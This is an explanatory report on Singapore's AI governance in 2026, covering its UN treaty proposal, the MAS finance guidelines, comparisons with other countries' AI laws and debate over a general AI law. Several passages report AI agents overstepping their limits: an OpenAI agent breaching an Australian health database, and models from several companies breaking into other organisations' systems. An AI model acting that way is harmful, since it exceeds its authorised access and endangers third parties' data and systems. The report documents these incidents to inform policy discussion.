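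Even a developer willing to share its models could not guarantee access to them. After a US order barred foreigners from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, a member of parliament asked how Singapore would secure frontier AI. MDDI (2026) replied in July that export controls and geopolitics would continue to shape access. It planned to work with several providers, and noted that most users in Singapore did not need frontier models. That is less reassuring for a safety institute, whose work includes finding out what the newest models can do.

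The government also wants AI companies to tell it about incidents early. K Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon in October, after an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian health database. AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026) reported that he asked for immediate transparency and early warning of incidents. Anthropic said the next day that it would share information about cyber incidents as quickly as it responsibly could, which lets the company decide the timing.

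### The proposal at the United Nations

On 26 September 2026, Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan told the UN General Assembly that countries should explore "all options", including a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. A framework convention, such as the UN's climate convention, is a broad treaty that sets principles and creates institutions. Its members usually negotiate the details later.

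Balakrishnan named three dangers: losing control of autonomous systems, people using AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and severe political, social and economic disruption. He called for rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they go wrong. He did not want to halt AI development, which he thought impossible given rivalry between the superpowers and the money involved. A day earlier, at the Asia Society, he had said that anyone who claimed "absolute control of the kill switch" was fooling people, according to IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026).

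He also suggested that the world might need a new institution to set common technical standards for AI. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he gave two models for it, the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The first helps countries agree on technical standards so that their networks can connect, while the second also sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Singapore's work on testing would fit easily into a standards body. An AI inspectorate would need access to the most valuable secrets of American and Chinese companies, and both governments would have to allow it.

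That same week, Singapore joined the European Union and more than 20 countries in a declaration led by Finland and Norway. It called for binding international oversight of frontier models instead of self-regulation by companies. This is firmer than the government's voluntary approach at home. The two positions can be consistent, because frontier developers pose larger risks than a local firm running a chatbot and are mostly outside Singapore's reach. But other governments may reasonably ask whether Singapore would accept binding duties for AI companies in its own territory.

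Balakrishnan's speech invited discussion of a treaty but offered no draft text or date for negotiations, and the response so far gives little sign that talks are near. At the Assembly, President Erdoğan of Turkey also called for a common legal framework. In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His requests for independent evaluation and more openness about incidents resemble Singapore's, but many governments and researchers wanted the same things, so this does not show that Singapore persuaded him. Singapore was not among the six countries that signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security that month (Nichols, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety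 and security*, 2026).

Less ambitious agreements may come sooner. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state at MDDI, thinks countries with different regulations can still find common ground on evaluation, incident reporting and communication (Lee, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026). Singapore must also decide how to deal with rival groups. In September, it was considering an invitation to join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. ASEAN had no common position on that body or on Pax Silica, a US-led AI coalition (CNA, *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives*, 2026). Joining one side's organisation could make Singapore less credible as a meeting place for both, but refusing every invitation would leave it with less say in the rules.

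### What others have adopted

IMDA's *Asia Tech x Singapore 2025 Recap* (2025) says Singapore "has been influencing global norms for AI" and cites the Consensus as an example. Conferences, playbooks and speeches show that Singapore is trying to influence those norms, but evidence that it has succeeded would have to come from another government or company using something it made.

ASEAN is the best example of Singapore's influence on AI governance abroad. The *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (2024) covers the same four areas as Singapore's framework for traditional AI, and its 2025 expansion for generative AI uses the same nine dimensions as Singapore's 2024 framework. Singapore leads ASEAN's working group on AI governance, so it had an unusually good chance to promote its own text, but the other members still had to agree to it. The guides are voluntary, and their publication does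 not show how many companies in the region follow them.

Singapore has had a more modest success in mapping AI Verify to American guidance. In 2023, IMDA and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a table that matches AI Verify's checks to the parts of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. A company that has documented its tests for AI Verify can see which of NIST's recommendations it has covered and avoid repeating that work. NIST did not adopt AI Verify by agreeing to the table, and no American regulator has to accept an AI Verify report. IMDA's draft ISO standard could go further, but only if the other national standards bodies approve it.

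## How does Singapore's plan compare with others, and does it need an AI law?

Singapore has no general AI law, but existing laws, such as those on personal data, still apply to companies that use AI. Regulators in finance and healthcare have also issued their own guidance on AI. Whether Singapore needs a new law depends on what the existing laws and guidance don't cover.

### The law that already applies

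In October 2025, Andre Low, an opposition member of parliament, asked how the government planned to regulate AI agents and whether it would take new legal powers. MDDI (2025) replied that broad laws, including the Personal Data Protection Act, the Workplace Fairness Act and the Broadcasting Act, already covered many of the risks.

A leak at the food company Bee Cheng Hiang shows how such laws can apply to AI. An employee used an AI-generated script to send emails and exposed more than 95,000 customers' addresses, according to AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026). The Personal Data Protection Act requires organisations to take reasonable steps to protect personal data, whether a person or an AI system wrote the script. The privacy regulator can fine a large company up to 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore.

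Parliament has also passed laws against particular kinds of misuse. One bans digitally manipulated content of candidates during elections, and the Online Criminal Harms Act lets the police disrupt scams that use AI. Conventus Law explains that under a newer online safety act, a commission will deal with harms such as AI-enabled harassment and doxxing (publishing someone's private details).

These laws do less about automated decisions. The Workplace Fairness Act will require employers who screen applicants with AI to treat them fairly, but it does not require a person to review each rejection. In July 2026, Alex Yeo of the ruling People's Action Party asked whether the government would require meaningful human oversight of fully automated decisions that materially affect people. MDDI (2026) pointed to the Act's fairness requirements and made no commitment on oversight. By contrast, the EU's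 data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects.

### Finance and healthcare

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has gone further than most of the country's regulators. It consulted on its Guidelines on AI Risk Management from November 2025 to January 2026 and issued them on 7 October 2026. The guidelines cover all financial institutions and all AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Firms should make clear who is accountable for AI risks, manage those risks from a system's development to its retirement, and take more care where the risk is greater. The parts on oversight and risk management take effect on 7 October 2027 and those on life-cycle controls a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's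 *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

Compliance Week's *Singapore regulator tells financial firms to tighten AI oversight* (2026) describes these as expectations that firms "must meet", which is stronger than their legal status. Breaching MAS guidelines is not an offence and carries no civil penalty. But MAS, which also licenses and inspects financial firms, may consider a breach when it assesses a firm's risk. A bank therefore has far more reason to follow these guidelines than a retailer has to follow IMDA's.

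The guidelines also partly answer the question about the bank's chatbot. A financial institution remains accountable for AI in its services even if another company develops, operates or provides it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

The financial industry helped to prepare for the change. In March 2026, MAS published a toolkit it had developed with a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for Asia's financial markets, told MAS that it strongly supported the aim of responsible AI adoption. This is some evidence that firms will cooperate, but not that they would accept fines.

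Rules for AI agents are less advanced. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reported that MAS would consult in 2027 on what further guidance firms need. MAS is also working with financial institutions and AI companies on a system to verify an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through, and to keep records for auditors.

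The Ministry of Health and the Health Sciences Authority updated their AI in Healthcare Guidelines in 2026. The guidelines set out good practice and are not binding on their own. But the authority has binding powers over medical devices, which can include software that diagnoses disease. A company may therefore need the authority's approval before selling an AI tool that reads X-rays, while a hospital would not need approval for a tool that plans staff shifts.

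### Four other approaches

The European Union (EU), South Korea and Japan have each passed a general AI law, although they differ greatly in what they require. The United States has no such law at federal level. This is how the five compared in late 2026:

| | Legal force | Who tests systems | Most capable models | Coordinating body | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Voluntary frameworks, alongside binding general and sector law | Companies, some using independent testers | No special duties; research and agreements with developers | National AI Council; MDDI leads policy | AI for the public good, for Singapore and the world |
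| EU | Binding law with large fines | Companies; outside bodies for some high-risk systems | Duties to test models, reduce risks and report serious incidents | AI Office and European AI Board | Trustworthy AI that respects health, safety and rights |
| South Korea | Binding law with small fines, after a grace period | Companies; certification is voluntary | Duties to manage risk above a computing threshold | Presidential committee; science ministry runs the law | Rights, quality of life and competitiveness |
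| Japan | Law without penalties | Companies, using government guidance | No special duties | AI Strategic Headquarters, led by the prime minister | To be the easiest country in which to develop and use AI |
| United States | No general federal law; some state laws | Companies; government by agreement | Voluntary government access before release; duties in some states | White House | Global dominance in AI |

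The EU's AI Act bans a few practices, such as some forms of social scoring, and a company that breaks a ban can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover. The Act also sets duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment. Companies were due to meet most of these duties from August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They are strictest for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

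South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Companies must tell people when they are using generative or "high-impact" AI, and developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations must manage safety risks throughout each model's life. The largest fine is 30 million won, or roughly US$20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For a large developer, an order to fix a problem and the bad publicity would probably matter more than the fine.

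Japan's approach is the closest to Singapore's. Its 2025 AI Promotion Act expects companies to cooperate with government policy and lets officials investigate harmful cases and give advice, but has no penalties. A similar law in Singapore would give officials a clearer mandate to investigate but change little for companies. MAS already has more influence over how banks use AI than a law like Japan's would give it.

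The Singapore government describes the United States as having "pivoted toward deregulation". That is broadly true of federal policy, but some states have added regulation. California, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The federal government has also become more involved in the release of powerful models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That same month, a federal export order on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models led the company to withdraw both until 1 July.

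A government can therefore intervene strongly without a general AI law, but companies have little warning of what it will demand. Singapore could not easily copy this approach, because American export controls work on companies that develop their models in the United States. Singapore's realistic choices are closer to those of the EU, South Korea and Japan, which also regulate many foreign companies' products.

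### Should guidance come first?

The Singapore government's main argument is that voluntary guidance lets it learn before it commits. In its July reply to Yeo, MDDI said sector guidelines "may not be for compliance at the outset" but give regulators useful feedback for later policy. Guidance is also easier to correct. IMDA revised its agentic framework four months after launching it, whereas amending an act would have required a parliamentary vote.

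The EU's experience supports this argument. It delayed its high-risk rules partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Singapore's government gave a similar reason in February 2026, soon after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Cai Yinzhou, another ruling-party member, asked whether IMDA would require content filters and watermarks for high-risk AI tools. MDDI (2026) answered that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing.

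That justifies not requiring systems to pass a test that experts have yet to agree on, but it does little to justify delaying simpler duties. A company can tell customers that they are dealing with an agent, or report that its agent broke into someone else's computer, without a testing standard. Parliament could write such duties into law and leave the details of testing to guidance.

Sylvia Lim, an opposition MP, raised the lack of enforcement in May 2026. She asked how the ministry would ensure human accountability for AI agents that deal with the public when companies have no explicit duty to disclose them. She also asked what would trigger a move from voluntary guidance to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. In reply, MDDI (2026) cited the framework's advice on disclosure and human review. It named no trigger, but said it would keep monitoring how sectors use agents and adjust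 the framework.

This reply describes what a careful company should do, but Lim also asked about companies that ignore the advice. The government's best answer is that existing laws punish many of the harms such companies might cause. A company that leaks customers' data can be fined whether or not it followed IMDA's framework. But those laws mostly take effect after something has gone wrong. A company that releases an untested agent may break no rule until the agent hurts someone, while careful competitors pay for testing. The companies that most need the guidance will probably be the least likely to follow it voluntarily.

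Guidance isn't always quick either. MAS's first principles for automated decisions date from 2018, and the last part of its new guidelines takes effect in 2028. The tools MAS built in between should make the guidelines more workable, but a decade would be far too long to wait for guidance on AI agents, which have changed greatly in the past year.

Singapore's small market is another reason for caution. The country develops few frontier models, so strict rules for their developers would fall mainly on foreign companies, which might release their products elsewhere first. This argument is much weaker against rules for organisations that use AI, because banks, hospitals and employers cannot easily leave Singapore to avoid a duty to tell people about an AI agent, and their regulators already know them.

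Incident reporting falls between these two groups, since the developer may be abroad and the victim in Singapore. In August, OpenAI discovered that its agent had breached the Australian health database in June, and it told the Australian authorities only weeks later. Alex Yam, a ruling-party member, asked in October whether developers had to notify Singapore's authorities promptly. Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state, mentioned no such duty. According to AsiaOne, he said Singapore "certainly welcomes" companies taking responsibility but could not wait for others to report that they were hacking it.

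Tan has a point, because criminals who use freely available models will not report themselves, and organisations need good defences anyway. But this does not weaken the case for requiring reports from companies that obey the law. Singapore already requires the owners of critical information infrastructure to report cyber incidents on their systems. If AI developers had a similar duty, these owners could learn of attacks they had not noticed. The duty would be hard to enforce abroad, though less so for developers with offices in Singapore.

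Compensation is an even harder problem. Suppose a small company's AI purchasing agent misreads a supplier's website and orders S$50,000 of parts that the company cannot return. IMDA's framework makes the company accountable for its agent. The company can recover the money from the agent's builder only if their contract allows it or the company can prove that the builder was careless, which may be difficult because the builder may hold most of the logs. A voluntary framework can recommend that contracts settle these questions, but it cannot help a company whose contract is unfair or doesn't address them.

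A general AI law would not automatically solve this problem. The EU's AI Act does not set out who must compensate a victim, and the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. The EU has extended its product liability rules to software, for products sold from 9 December 2026. Those rules cover people who suffer injury or damage to private property, so they would not help a company that bought the wrong parts. If Singapore wants clearer liability, changing its contract, negligence or product liability law may help more than copying the AI Act.

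### How the government's position moved in 2026

At the start of the year, the government relied on existing laws and voluntary guidance. In the 2026 Update, published two weeks after its reply to Lim, it promised to assess the need for horizontal AI legislation. Yeo then asked when a high-risk use of AI would warrant regulation. MDDI named three factors: how people deploy the technology, what harm it may cause, and whether existing measures address that harm effectively.

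These factors are sensible, but they don't set thresholds, so two people could apply them to an AI system that rejects job applicants and disagree about whether it needs a new rule. MDDI has nonetheless continued to rely on them. When asked about mandatory disclosures for sensitive uses such as healthcare, it cited the same factors and described IMDA's transparency guidelines for chatbots as a voluntary baseline. When a member asked about tighter rules for agents, MDDI pointed back to its July reply.

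Ministers began to speak more firmly about safeguards in September, after several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. On 17 September, Josephine Teo compared AI with civil aviation, where thousands of standards and regulations keep passengers safe. She wrote, "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI" (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*).

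The comparison with aviation supports a larger role for law than Singapore now gives it. Airlines cannot opt out of safety rules, and a new type of airliner needs certification before it carries passengers. The domestic measures Teo then cited, AI Verify, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the Model AI Governance Frameworks, impose no duties on companies. She also said that safeguards for advanced AI needed more research and testing, so she was describing a long-term aim, not announcing a bill.

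Teo went a little further on 2 October, saying that frontier companies' safeguards against misuse were important but insufficient, partly because criminals can run openly available models themselves. She said testing should provide the evidence for "the limits to set for AI systems" (Chee, 2026, *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach*). Four days later, she told parliament that the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, but did not say whether these would be legal duties (CNA, 2026, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*).

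The next day, Tan told parliament that the risks of agentic AI were "extensions of existing challenges", much as MDDI had told Low a year earlier. He added that the government would keep reviewing whether to update its rules on incident reporting.

In a November discussion of who is responsible for AI agents, Tin Pei Ling, a ruling-party member, proposed a national registry where people could verify an agent's identity and what it is allowed to do. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, supported the aim but said the government would build on emerging standards and assess whether a registry "may eventually be needed", AsiaOne reported. IMDA is exploring with Google, Cloudflare and other companies whether the internet's domain name system, which matches website names to addresses, could also identify agents. GovTech is building an internal registry of government agents and the officers responsible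 for them.

Lau said, "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us." The proposed registry could help a victim find the person or company behind an agent, but it would not establish whether they owed the victim money.

By early December 2026, MAS had issued its guidelines for finance, but the government had not announced an AI bill covering all sectors, a mandatory list of high-risk uses or a duty on developers to report incidents. Nor had it set a date for finishing its assessment of a general law. In the 2026 Update, however, it promised to bring parliament a Digital Infrastructure Act that would raise sustainability standards for data centres.
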